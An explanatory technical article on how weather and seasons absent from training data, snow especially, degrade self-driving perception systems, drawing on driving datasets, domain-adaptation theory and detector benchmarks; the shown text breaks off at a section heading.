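# Seasonal and environmental distribution shift in deployed perception systems

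## What seasonal shift is and why training data miss it

Seasonal and environmental distribution shift occurs when a machine-learning system is used in weather, light or seasons that its training data did not include. It matters most for perception systems, software that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". Self-driving cars, drones and the automatic cameras that biologists use to count wildlife all depend on such software. Snow is the standard example, partly because it changes so much at once and partly because most early driving data came from places and months without it.

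In late 2018, according to a February 2020 press account, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Ontario trained a car on annotated driving data from Germany. It recognised Canadian cars and pedestrians well despite the change of continent, but did much worse in heavy Ontario snow.

Krzysztof Czarnecki, who leads the Waterloo team, told Caldwell in *Teaching self-driving cars how to handle the worst of winter* that in snow a self-driving car "might miss a vehicle, might miss a pedestrian". His collaborator Steven Waslander of the University of Toronto blamed the training data, telling U of T Engineering that there were plenty of great datasets but "they were collected on sunny, summer days".

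A later experiment used a similar pairing of German training data and Ontario snow. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports on detectors trained on KITTI, a 2012 dataset from Karlsruhe, and tested on snow recordings from the Waterloo region. On the first of the paper's four accuracy scores, these detectors scored 6.8 for cars and 11.2 for pedestrians, while detectors trained on the snow recordings scored 47.9 and 41.6. Snow probably does not account for all of that gap, since the two datasets also differ in country, vehicle and sensors.

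### Training, validation and deployment

To build a perception system, a team first records data by driving a car fitted with cameras and often LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Annotators then mark the cars, pedestrians and other objects in a selection of frames. During training, a program runs the model on these frames, compares its output with the annotators' labels, and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the differences. The model learns what counts as a pedestrian only from these labelled examples.

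Engineers hold back some labelled data for validation, to check how the model performs on frames outside the training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the fuller process for safety-critical systems. Developers keep the training and verification data separate, and independent testers check the model. If it falls short, the developers gather more data or rewrite the requirements. After verification, they deploy the model with a monitor running alongside it.

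Testing a model on held-out data shows whether it has memorised its training frames, but not whether the recordings lack certain conditions, because the validation frames normally come from the same recordings.

Even a carefully balanced dataset can omit a season. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes a widely used set of street images from 50 cities, mostly German. Each city falls entirely within the training, validation or test set, and the three sets are balanced by region, city size and time of year. But the images cover only spring, summer and autumn, so none of the three sets includes winter.

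Cordts and colleagues also checked whether any of those factors affected accuracy. Region and city size changed the score by less than 1.5 percentage points. Time of year had a larger effect, even though the dataset lacks the hardest season. The model scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the recording year than on the test set as a whole, which they attributed to the softer light of cloudy autumn days. Training specifically for cool or warm weather improved accuracy in that weather but not on the balanced set.

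A hypothetical example shows how a validation set with little or no fog can hide a detector's failures in fog. Suppose the detector misses 2% of objects in ordinary weather and 60% in fog. If a share q of the validation objects appear in fog, the measured miss rate is (1 − q) × 2% + q × 60%. With no fog in the validation set, the measured rate is 2%. If q is 0.13%, which is fog's share of the validation images in one large dataset described below, the rate is 2.08%, an increase too small to notice. If a tenth of the objects in deployment then appear in fog, the overall miss rate rises to 7.8%, and the rate in fog is still 60%.

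### Conditions, subpopulations and the operational design domain

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Hodge and colleagues single out covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays constant. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Snow largely causes covariate shift, since it changes how a pedestrian looks in an image but not the correct label.

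A condition is an environmental state that affects the sensor data, such as falling snow, snow cover, fog, flood water or low sun. Falling snow and snow cover are separate conditions because snow can stay on a road for weeks after it stops falling. A subpopulation is a subset of the data that shares a property, such as all frames with snow on the road. A missing condition is one that occurs in deployment but has no or almost no examples in the training data.

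The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system is supposed to operate. Hodge and colleagues point out that a model only approximates this domain, so it may not have learned parts of it. In their example, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images is still part of the domain, even though the model may not have learned it.

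Whether snow is inside a system's operating domain depends on what the operator has promised. If a robotaxi service suspends operation in snow, a snowstorm is outside the domain, and the system must detect it and stop. If a service promises to run all winter on a model trained on summer data, snow is inside the domain, so the car has no rule requiring it to stop, even though no test has shown that the model works in snow.

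### What winter changes

In *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*, a February 2025 interview in Changing Lanes, Waslander lists five effects of bad weather on an automated car. The first three affect perception: the surroundings look different, the sensors deliver worse data, and other road users behave differently. The other two are that decisions get more complicated and the tyres lose traction.

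Snow cover hides lane markings and kerbs. Scale, the company that labelled the Waterloo team's snow recordings, says snow also lowers colour contrast, which makes trees, snow-covered parked cars and pedestrians harder to pick out. In Insurance Journal's *Driving in Snow* (2018), the managing director of Waterloo's automotive research centre recalled a vehicle whose LiDAR data led it to mistake an ice patch for a pothole.

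Falling snow obscures detail in camera images and adds false points to LiDAR scans. It also builds up on the sensors. When Denver's transit agency tested a driverless shuttle from January to August 2019, the shuttle's sensors malfunctioned in snow and heavy rain and the service had disruptions, according to Physics Today's *Self-driving cars face a cloudy future* (2019).

Even clean sensors can give conflicting readings. Michigan Tech's *Driving in the Snow is a Team Effort for AI Sensors* (2021) describes a deer that appeared in researchers' winter recordings. The LiDAR data indicated a 30% chance of an obstacle, the camera 50%, and the infrared sensor 90%.

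Behaviour on the road also changes in winter. Cars slide through stop signs, people push cars out of snowbanks, and ploughs hold up traffic. Waslander points out that some of this happens only in winter, so a summer dataset has no examples of it. Winter also brings new objects, such as snowplough trucks, which have 1,497 labelled instances in the Waterloo region's snow dataset.

These changes call for different remedies. Where snow merely looks unfamiliar, the uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of training data and can be reduced by adding more. More training data cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which arises where flakes or a caked lens have destroyed the information. A single snowy frame can contain both kinds, so how far new recordings can close the winter gap depends a good deal on the mix.

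Snow is only one case among many:

- Floods turn the road surface into a reflecting sheet of unknown depth. *FRED* (2026), a dataset of flooded roads, notes several reported incidents of autonomous vehicles failing in flood water and a lack of data on the subject.
- Wildfire smoke cuts visibility much as fog does, and tints the daylight too.
- Leaf fall changes the outline of every tree-lined street, which is awkward for software that recognises places by their appearance.
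- Low sun throws glare into cameras and stretches shadows across the road.

### Why the recordings lack winter

Dataset makers sometimes leave out winter on purpose. Cordts and colleagues chose not to record in heavy rain or snow because they thought such conditions needed specialised techniques and datasets. This was reasonable for a research benchmark, but it becomes a problem when others train on the benchmark and forget what it excludes.

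More often, the recording campaign is short. Cityscapes was recorded over several months. The Waterloo and Toronto groups recorded their own winter dataset, the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC), on three days in March 2018 and February 2019 (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020, *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*). Oxford RobotCar covers a year of driving, but Pitropov and colleagues count only one drive in snow.

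Geography also helps explain why training data miss seasonal shift. In 2018, Insurance Journal reported that self-driving cars were mostly tested in "balmy U.S. states". According to the February 2025 interview in Changing Lanes, robotaxis were still operating in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas but not in New York or Toronto, chiefly because of the weather. Waymo has since begun to expand to snowy cities.

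Severe weather is rare even in cold places. The CADC teams went looking for snow in southwestern Ontario and recorded more than 1,000 km of driving over two winters. According to U of T Engineering, they selected about 33 km of it, roughly 3%, as harsh and snowy.

Snowy scenes also take longer to label. Fine annotation of a Cityscapes image, with every pixel assigned to a class, took a little over 1.5 hours on average. An image in *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a dataset of fog, night, rain and snow from Switzerland, took 3.3 hours, or about 13,200 hours for all 4,006 images. Annotators first labelled only what was unmistakable in the bad-weather image, then returned to the unclear regions with the help of the original video and a clear-weather image of the same spot. They also used the extra time to produce a map of the regions that were unreadable at first.

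Skipping that effort can lead to wrong labels. Sakaridis and colleagues criticise BDD100K, a large and varied American driving dataset, for using the same pixel-labelling process in bad weather as in good, which they say led to severe errors. A dataset with such errors includes images of bad weather but trains the model on incorrect labels for them.

### How much snow the well-known datasets contain

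BDD100K has more snow than many general datasets. Its training images are tagged as snowy 7.9% of the time, according to the full count of weather tags in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026). Several other well-known datasets had no snow images.

| Dataset | Snow | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | None (clear weather only) | Pitropov and colleagues |
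| Cityscapes | Heavy snow left out by design | Cordts and colleagues |
| nuScenes, Argoverse, Waymo Open | No snow sequences as of December 2019 | Pitropov and colleagues |
| BDD100K, object detection (training) | 5,549 of 69,863 images (7.9%) | *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* |
| ACDC | 1,000 of 4,006 images (25%), by design | Sakaridis and colleagues |

BDD100K's validation set closely matches its training set, with snow in 769 of 10,000 images (7.7%). Both sets have almost no fog, which appears in 130 training images and 13 validation images. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) left fog out of its BDD100K tests because 13 images cannot give a representative result. Some combinations of weather and time of day are also rare. Snow at night makes up 3.2% of the training images, and snow at dawn or dusk makes up 0.6%.

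The 7.9% share may also overstate how much hard winter driving the dataset contains, because each image has a single weather tag with no severity level, so light flurries and a blizzard count the same. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* ran a detector trained on everyday photographs on BDD100K and measured how far its pattern of hits and false alarms on vehicles shifted from clear daytime. The shift was 0.42 for daytime snow, within the noise level of 0.44, and 1.88 for clear night. Much of the tagged snow may be mild, or that detector may be robust to snow, but the tags don't have enough detail to tell which.

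CADC grades snowfall on a finer scale. Pitropov and colleagues filtered out snowflakes from LiDAR scans and counted the points removed near the car. They call 25 to 249 points light snowfall and 750 to 1,500 extreme. They recorded snow on the road separately and found it in 57 of the 75 drives.

### Average precision

Most studies of object detection in bad weather report average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100, that reflects both missed objects and false detections. A detector draws boxes and gives each one a confidence value. To compute AP, an evaluation program sorts the boxes from most to least confident. After each box, it calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

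Take a street with four pedestrians and a detector that draws four boxes:

| Rank | What is in the box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 3 | Lamp post | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Each pedestrian contributes the precision at the point where the detector found them, and the one it missed contributes zero. AP is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. Suppose that on the same street in snow, the detector's first and third boxes are correct, its second marks a snowbank, and there are no more boxes. AP falls to (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.42. mAP is the mean of AP over all object classes.

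That fall is 27 points on the 100-point scale, or 39% of the original score, and papers report such drops both ways. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) use the percentage in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, subtracting bad-weather mAP from clear-weather mAP and dividing the result by clear-weather mAP. They set any improvement to zero, so their drop figures can't show when a detector did better in bad weather.

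The measured loss also depends on what counts as a correct box. The usual measure is overlap, the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box divided by the total area they cover. Some papers accept an overlap of 0.5 (AP50), and others average over stricter thresholds (AP). In *BDD100K* (2018), a detector trained on daytime images scored 30.6 AP by day and 23.6 at other times, a loss of 23%. By AP50, the same detector scored 56.0 and 46.1, a loss of 18%.

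AP also tends to be lower on larger test sets, so *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* cut its clear, rainy and snowy test sets to 725 images each.

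## What theory says about a condition absent from training

As in the earlier fog example, a perception system's overall error is an average over conditions, weighted by how common each one is. For clear weather and snow,

deployment error = (1 − p) × clear-weather error + p × snow error,

where p is the share of snow. Take a detector that gets 5% of objects wrong in clear weather and 30% wrong in snow. If snow makes up 4% of a year's driving, the yearly error is 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30%, or 6.0%. If snow makes up 40% of January's driving, January's error is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30%, or 15%. The yearly figure is only one point above the clear-weather error, so an engineer who reads nothing else has little reason to expect a bad January.

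Judging a system by its yearly average error also discourages work on snow. Cutting the clear-weather error from 5% to 4% lowers the yearly average by 0.96 points, while cutting the snow error from 30% to 10% lowers it by only 0.8 points. In January, the same two changes lower the average error by 0.6 and 8 points.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use the same formula for any number of groups. They treat training data and deployment data as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. Since nobody knows the future proportions, they look for the model that does best under the least favourable mix. This means minimising the error of the worst group, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. In the example, that worst case is 30%. *ProME* (2026), a paper on the same problem, goes further and uses performance on the weakest group to judge whether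 a deployed model is usable at all. This test suits a service that must run all winter better than one that can park its cars when snow starts.

To use the formula, someone has to supply the snow error, and a team without snowy data has never measured it.

### Three kinds of shift at once

Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describes covariate shift alongside two other standard kinds of distribution shift, label shift and concept shift. Here x is an input and y its correct label. The snow examples are illustrations.

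| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the inputs | p(y\|x) | A pedestrian's coat and the pavement both turn white |
| Label shift | p(y), how common each label is | p(x\|y) | Fewer cyclists, more snowploughs |
| Concept shift | p(y\|x), what an input means | p(x) | A small cluster of LiDAR points in front of the car is usually an object in July and often snowflakes in January |

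A snowstorm brings all three together. Each definition also holds something fixed, and in a real storm none of those things stays fixed.

Covariate shift and label shift call for different corrections. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two classes whose inputs form overlapping bell curves. In deployment, the mix of inputs changes. An analyst who assumes covariate shift estimates the new error by weighting each old example by how much more common its input has become, while one who assumes label shift weights it by how much more common its label has become. The two methods give different error estimates for the same classifier, and the available data fit both assumptions.

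### Why clear-weather data cannot reveal the snow error

Suppose detector A is an ordinary model that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. Detector B gives A's answer when the road is dark and the opposite answer when the road is white with snow. The two always agree on clear images, so they have the same training and validation error. If A is wrong on 30% of snowy images, B is wrong on 70%. Any method that estimates the error on snowy images from results on clear ones must give the same estimate for both detectors, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

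Detector B is hard to rule out, even though it sounds contrived. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network could have learned to tell them apart but swap its answer if that pixel is yellow. This rule fits the training photos perfectly and is nearly as easy for a network to represent as the right one. Nobody expects a real network to behave this way, but classical learning theory can't explain why it doesn't.

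Less extreme versions of this problem occur in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that training pipelines in computer vision, medical imaging and other fields can produce many models with equally good held-out scores, some of which behave very differently from one another in deployment.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher et al., 2026) shows the effect with a sine curve. The researchers trained two networks of identical design on the curve between −π and π. One received x as input, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of about 0.3% inside the training range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%.

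They also prove a limit on how well any test can tell two candidate rules apart. Let ε be the typical gap between the rules inside the training range, σ the noise in the labels, and n the number of independent examples. No test can guarantee picking the true rule with a probability above Φ(√n × ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is a hundredth of the noise, the limit is 52% with 100 examples and 69% with 10,000. If the two rules agree exactly in clear weather, the gap is zero and the limit stays at 50% however many clear frames the team collects. Cross-validation, in which engineers repeatedly hold back a different part of the training data, is subject to the same limit.

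A little data from just outside the training range can show which of the rules that fit the training data equally well is right. If the rules differ there by an amount equal to the noise, the best test on 16 examples picks the right one 98% of the time. For winter, the equivalent data would be a few labelled drives in sleet or light flurries. These drives help only if the rules already differ in such conditions. A detector that works in flurries but fails once snow covers the kerbs would pass the test.

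Unlabelled snowy images alone are not enough to determine how accurate a classifier trained without snow will be on them. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be identified only when the assumptions about the shift also determine the correct labels for that data, so estimating the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model.

Their own estimator assumes that a model's confidence relates to its accuracy in the same way before and after the shift. If the model is right on 95% of validation images taken in clear weather, the estimator sets a confidence threshold that 95% of those images exceed. If only 70% of snowy images exceed the same threshold, the estimated error on snow is 30%. In their experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. They stress, however, that it must fail on some kinds of shift. For example,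 if a detector confidently labeled snowbanks as parked cars, the method would underestimate its error.

### Why reweighting does not help

Engineers often deal with a rare condition by using importance weighting, which weights each training example by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. If snowy frames make up 1% of the training data and 40% of the deployment data in January, each snowy training frame counts 40 times and each clear one about 0.6 times.

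With no snow in training, the snow weight is 0.4 divided by zero, and there are no snow frames to apply it to. Only the clear frames remain, each with a weight of 0.6. Because the calculation omits the snow term, it gives a weighted error of 0.6 × 5%, or 3%, while the true January error is 15%.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that whenever some test data lie outside the range of the training data, the weighted loss is lower than the true loss for every model. How much this hurts depends on what the unseen data look like.

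Their demonstration uses four squares in a two-by-two grid, each entirely red or entirely blue. The model trains on 200 points from the two left squares, red on top and blue below, and has to predict the colours in all four. The training distribution is the same in both versions of the problem. In the first, the right squares have the same colours as the left squares beside them, and weighting works well. In the second, the colours on the right are swapped, and its expected accuracy is at most 50%, the same as guessing.

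*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves a related result for learners that also have unlabelled deployment data. Two tasks can look the same in all the data available for training, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

Fang and colleagues fix the method by adding a few labelled examples from the unseen region and training on them directly, without weights. In the toy grid problem, one labelled point in each unseen square was enough because it represented the whole square. Real conditions vary more, so a single snowy frame doesn't represent a winter. Even so, the fix works because it adds data from the missing condition, which no choice of weights can replace.

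Worst-group training calculates the model's error on each group in the training data and adjusts the model to reduce the largest error. It fails for a condition absent from that data because a group with no examples has no error to calculate.

Yang and colleagues tested this in practice, although not on driving data. They trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. One experiment rebalanced the data used to train the final part of the network, so that each group counted equally (or each class, where group labels were missing). The effect on worst-group accuracy depended on the type of shift:

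- It rose by 8.1 points where an irrelevant attribute went along with the label in training.
- It rose by 11.9 points where some classes were rare.
- It did not change where some attributes were rare.
- It fell by 0.4 points where some attributes were absent from training, as snow is from a summer dataset.

### The domain adaptation bound

The best-known guarantee for a model that moves from one kind of data to another comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers models that answer yes-or-no questions, which is simpler than drawing boxes around objects. For any model in a chosen family of models,

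snow error ≤ clear-weather error + ½d + λ.

The clear-weather error is the only term the team already knows, and it is 5% in the running example.

The divergence, d, measures how much the disagreement between two models can change from clear images to snowy ones. Any two models in the family give different answers on some fraction of clear images and some fraction of snowy images. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of models, is ½d, so ½d lies between 0 and 1. Estimating d requires snowy images but no labels.

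The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of clear error and snow error that any single model in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the family does well on both, and training on clear images can't be expected to produce a good snow detector. With a clear error of 5%, a ½d of 10% and a λ of 4%, the snow error could be at most 5% + 10% + 4%, or 19%.

For snow, ½d is likely to be far higher than 10%. Detectors A and B agree on every clear image and disagree on every snowy one. If the family contains both, ½d is 1, and the bound exceeds 100%. The bound still holds, but it has no practical use. Aaronson and colleagues make the same complaint about their photos of cats and dogs, where changing the colour of one pixel can raise the divergence to its maximum.

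The bound also includes an allowance for estimating d from a limited sample, equal to 4√((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m). Here m is the number of unlabelled images from each kind of weather, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. With a V of 1,000, a million images of each kind and a δ of 5%, the allowance is 0.68, or 68 percentage points, before counting any real difference between clear weather and snow. Modern networks usually have a much higher V, which makes the allowance larger for the same number of images.

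If no two models in the family react very differently to snow, and some model does well in both kinds of weather, the bound guarantees that a detector with a low clear-weather error will also have a fairly low snow error. A high bound doesn't mean the detector will fail, because the bound is only an upper limit on the snow error.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that adaptation may work poorly even when the divergence is zero, since λ can still be large. This could happen if January's LiDAR scans had the same statistics as July's, but January's clusters of points came from snowflakes instead of objects. Measuring λ requires labelled data from snow, so a team without any can't calculate the whole bound.

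The impossibility paper by Ben-David and colleagues shows that even if labels keep their meaning, success isn't guaranteed unless the training and deployment inputs are also similar and a single model can do well on both. This holds for every learning method that has no labelled examples from deployment.

The 2010 theory also covers a team that has some labelled snowy examples and trains on a blend, α × snow error + (1 − α) × clear-weather error. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the blend differs from the true snow error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). If ½d + λ is 0.5, the difference is at most 50 percentage points when α is 0 and 10 points when α is 0.8. A higher α gives more weight to a small number of snowy examples, so chance affects the result more. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly the error falls as the team labels more snowy examples.

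### Why frame counts mislead

These theorems assume that each example is drawn independently, but neighbouring frames from a moving car show the same street in the same weather.

If each of n independent examples has a chance p of containing snow, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 4%, 100 examples give a 98% chance, and a million make it practically certain. But a million frames recorded in July are not independent, because they share the same month, and none of them contains snow.

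At ten frames per second, a million frames is about 28 hours of driving, or four seven-hour days. If snow falls on 4% of days and a team picks its four days at random from the whole year, it has a 15% chance of recording any snow. It would need 74 days for a 95% chance, or about 1,500 days for a condition that occurs on one day in 500. A team that records on consecutive days would have a lower chance and need more days, because snowy days come in runs.

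Statisticians often handle such clustering with an effective sample size. If each drive has m frames and frames from the same drive have correlation ρ, an average such as a miss rate estimated from n frames is as precise as one estimated from n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames. With a ρ of 0.1, a million frames from 20 drives are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. Recording twice as many drives would double that number, but a higher frame rate would barely change it.

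It is therefore more useful to count the storms, days and places in a dataset than its drives or frames. The CADC winter dataset has 75 drives, but they come from three days in one part of Ontario. A detector trained on them would see many streets and vehicles in snow, but only a few kinds of snowy weather. Similarly, a test error rate measured on thousands of frames from one storm may look precise but be a poor guide to the next storm.

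### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A perception system's error in snow can be epistemic, caused by a lack of training data, or aleatoric, caused by the snow destroying information. The share of each determines how much further the error can fall once a team has recorded enough storms.

*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) measures success against the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the new data. This floor corresponds to the aleatoric part of the error. If the floor in snow is 12%, better training can reduce a detector's 30% error by at most 18 percentage points. The floor depends on what the sensors record, so a heated lens or an added radar can lower it even though more camera images can't. Paired recordings of the same scene in clear weather and snow can help separate the floor from the error that better training could remove.

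One common way to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is to train several models and compare their predictions on the same image. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance of a pedestrian and another gives 10%. Their average, 50%, has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement and count as epistemic. If both models give 50%, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it counts as aleatoric.

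This method can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when a condition is absent from training. Models trained on the same summer data may all make the same error on a snowy image, and their agreement lowers the estimate.

### The case for optimism

These results show that clear-weather data can't guarantee that a detector trained in summer will work in snow, but they don't mean that it must fail there. In practice, many models work well on data unlike their training data, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues regard bounds based on the distance between datasets as often too pessimistic.

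Aaronson and colleagues offer an explanation of how a learned rule can work in conditions absent from training. Suppose the correct answer and the learned rule each depend on only a few features of the input. Given enough training examples, a rule that fits them will also work on new data as long as those features have the same distribution as before, even if everything else changes completely. A pedestrian detector that relied on height, outline and movement could then work in snow even if its training data contained none, because a white pavement would not affect its output. The number of extra examples needed to find the right features grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so searching through a million features takes about twice as many extra examples as searching through a thousand.

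But the features must match for the rule the detector learned as well as for the correct rule. Detector B fails this condition because it uses the colour of the road, which never varied in training.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues work out how much data it takes to choose the right features, assuming that suitable ones exist. Applied to snow, their results give three cases:

- Clear-weather data are enough if every feature that works in summer also works in winter. A summer dataset with pale concrete, wet asphalt and red brick might help here, because a rule based on road colour would already fail on it.
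- Unlabelled snowy images are enough if the bad features give themselves away by taking values in snow that never occurred in summer.
- Labelled snowy images are necessary if two features both look normal in snow but lead to different answers. The number required can be fairly small, since the labels only have to settle which feature to trust.

The sine experiment shows how much the choice of features can matter. Aguilar and colleagues also tested TabPFN, which other researchers had trained to make predictions from tables of numbers. Outside the training range, the same model had an error of 226.2% when it received x and 0.1% when it received sin x and cos x. Sine and cosine place the new points on the same circle as the old ones, so the model no longer has to extrapolate. Height above the ground, measured by LiDAR, might similarly keep pedestrians in snow within the range of the training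 data. But the researchers knew their curve was periodic, and nobody has an equally complete description of how winter changes sensor data.

Broader pretraining may supply some of the missing features. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently when they pretrained their image models on larger and more varied datasets. Such datasets may well include snowy scenes, so a detector pretrained on one could have been exposed to plenty of snow even if its labelled driving data had none.

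## Models trained in one season and tested in another

The most direct way to measure the effect of a missing condition is a source-only test, in which researchers train a model on one condition and run it on another without adaptation. Mahin and colleagues published such a test of five object detectors for cars, buses, trucks and people in November 2026. They trained each detector on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then ran it on the fog, rain, snow and night images of ACDC, the Swiss bad-weather dataset.

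Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, a fast design that predicts all its boxes in one pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, a network that relates every part of the image to every other part. Scores are AP50 averaged over the four classes, on the 100-point scale.

| Detector | Clear mAP | Snow mAP | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
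|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 46.1 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 51.4 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 51.6 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 47.0 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 21.1 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Night cost every detector at least half its score, snow cost 16% to 24%, and fog cost almost nothing.

DETR scored so low in clear weather that its losses are weak evidence about transformers in general. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector once, with one random seed, so gaps of a few points between detectors may be chance. They also count 1,661 rain images, but ACDC has only about 1,000.

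Fog can impair detectors trained on clear images. In *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), a detector trained on clear Cityscapes images scored 29.6 on Cityscapes streets with simulated fog, while one trained on foggy images scored 48.7.

### What is behind the snow figure

The loss in snow varied widely among the four classes. The table shows the results for YOLO11m, the best of the five detectors, and its last column gives each class's contribution to the fall in mAP.

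| Class | Objects in the snow images | Clear AP | Snow AP | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,371 | 83.1 | 83.5 | −1% |
| Person | 778 | 63.9 | 57.5 | 10% |
| Truck | 173 | 63.4 | 39.2 | 36% |
| Bus | 68 | 62.3 | 26.0 | 55% |

Buses make up 2% of the objects but account for more than half of the loss, because mAP gives each class equal weight. If classes were weighted by their number of objects in the snow images, the score would fall from 77.3 to 74.1, a loss of 4% instead of 24%. Equal weighting is defensible, since a car that overlooks buses is dangerous however rare they are, but the 24% loss does not mean that the detector stopped detecting a quarter of the objects.

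The other detectors show the same pattern. Bus AP fell by 45% to 66%, truck AP by 24% to 40%, and person AP by 1% to 11%. Four of the five detectors did slightly better on cars in snow than in clear weather, which the paper's measure counts as zero loss.

Sixty-eight buses is a small sample. The detectors found between 18 and 29 of them. YOLOv8n found 20, or 29%, compared with 49% of the 754 buses in the clear test images. If the 68 buses were independent examples, the plausible range for its true detection rate would be about 19% to 40%, so at least part of the drop would be real. But several labels may show the same bus in different frames, which would widen the range.

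The result is also harder to interpret because BDD100K comes from the United States and ACDC from Switzerland, and they used different cameras. Swiss buses may look unfamiliar to a detector trained on American ones. YOLO11m scored 69.3 on Swiss buses in fog, higher than on American buses in clear weather, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because the fog images contained only 23 buses.

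The Swiss setting may also have made cars easier to detect. The clear American test images contain about 11 cars each, and the snowy Swiss ones contain fewer than 5. Less crowded streets have fewer cars partly hidden behind others, which could offset any loss in detection caused by snow. The steady car score is therefore weak evidence that snow does not harm car detection.

### Calibration error and the objects it leaves out

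Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence remained trustworthy. Their measure was expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between how confident a detector is and how often it is right. To compute it, an evaluation program sorts the detector's boxes into bins by confidence. In each bin it compares the mean confidence with the share of boxes that are correct, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of boxes:

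ECE = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |share correct − mean confidence|

Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 300 boxes with a confidence of 0.3, of which 90 are correct. The first bin has a gap of 0.2 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.05.

The three YOLO detectors had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 to 0.02 in every condition. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.24 in snow, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.54.

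YOLO11m's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.021 to 0.014 at night, but it found only 36% of the people, compared with 55% in clear daylight, and 5 of the 22 trucks. ECE doesn't account for missed objects because it is calculated only from the boxes a detector draws and their confidence values. For example, if a detector draws only 10 boxes in scenes containing 1,000 pedestrians, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 9 of the boxes are correct, its ECE is zero.

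Thousands of boxes with confidence near zero can also lower a detector's ECE. If nearly all of them are wrong, they count as well calibrated, and there are enough of them to outweigh the rest in the average. For a car that slows down when confidence drops, a low ECE would not show whether the detector had missed objects.

Semantic segmentation avoids this blind spot because the model assigns every pixel to a class, such as road, sky or person, with a confidence value. *Semantic Prism* (2026) measures calibration error, among other things, for a model trained on Cityscapes and run unchanged on 406 ACDC images.

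A model's pixel confidence can also be unreliable. ACDC introduces a score that rewards low confidence in regions that annotators could not read from the bad-weather image alone. A DeepLabv3+ network trained on ACDC's labels scored 70.0 when every pixel was treated as certain, 67.8 with the network's actual confidence, and 73.3 with the annotators' map of unreadable regions.

### ACDC's clear-weather reference images

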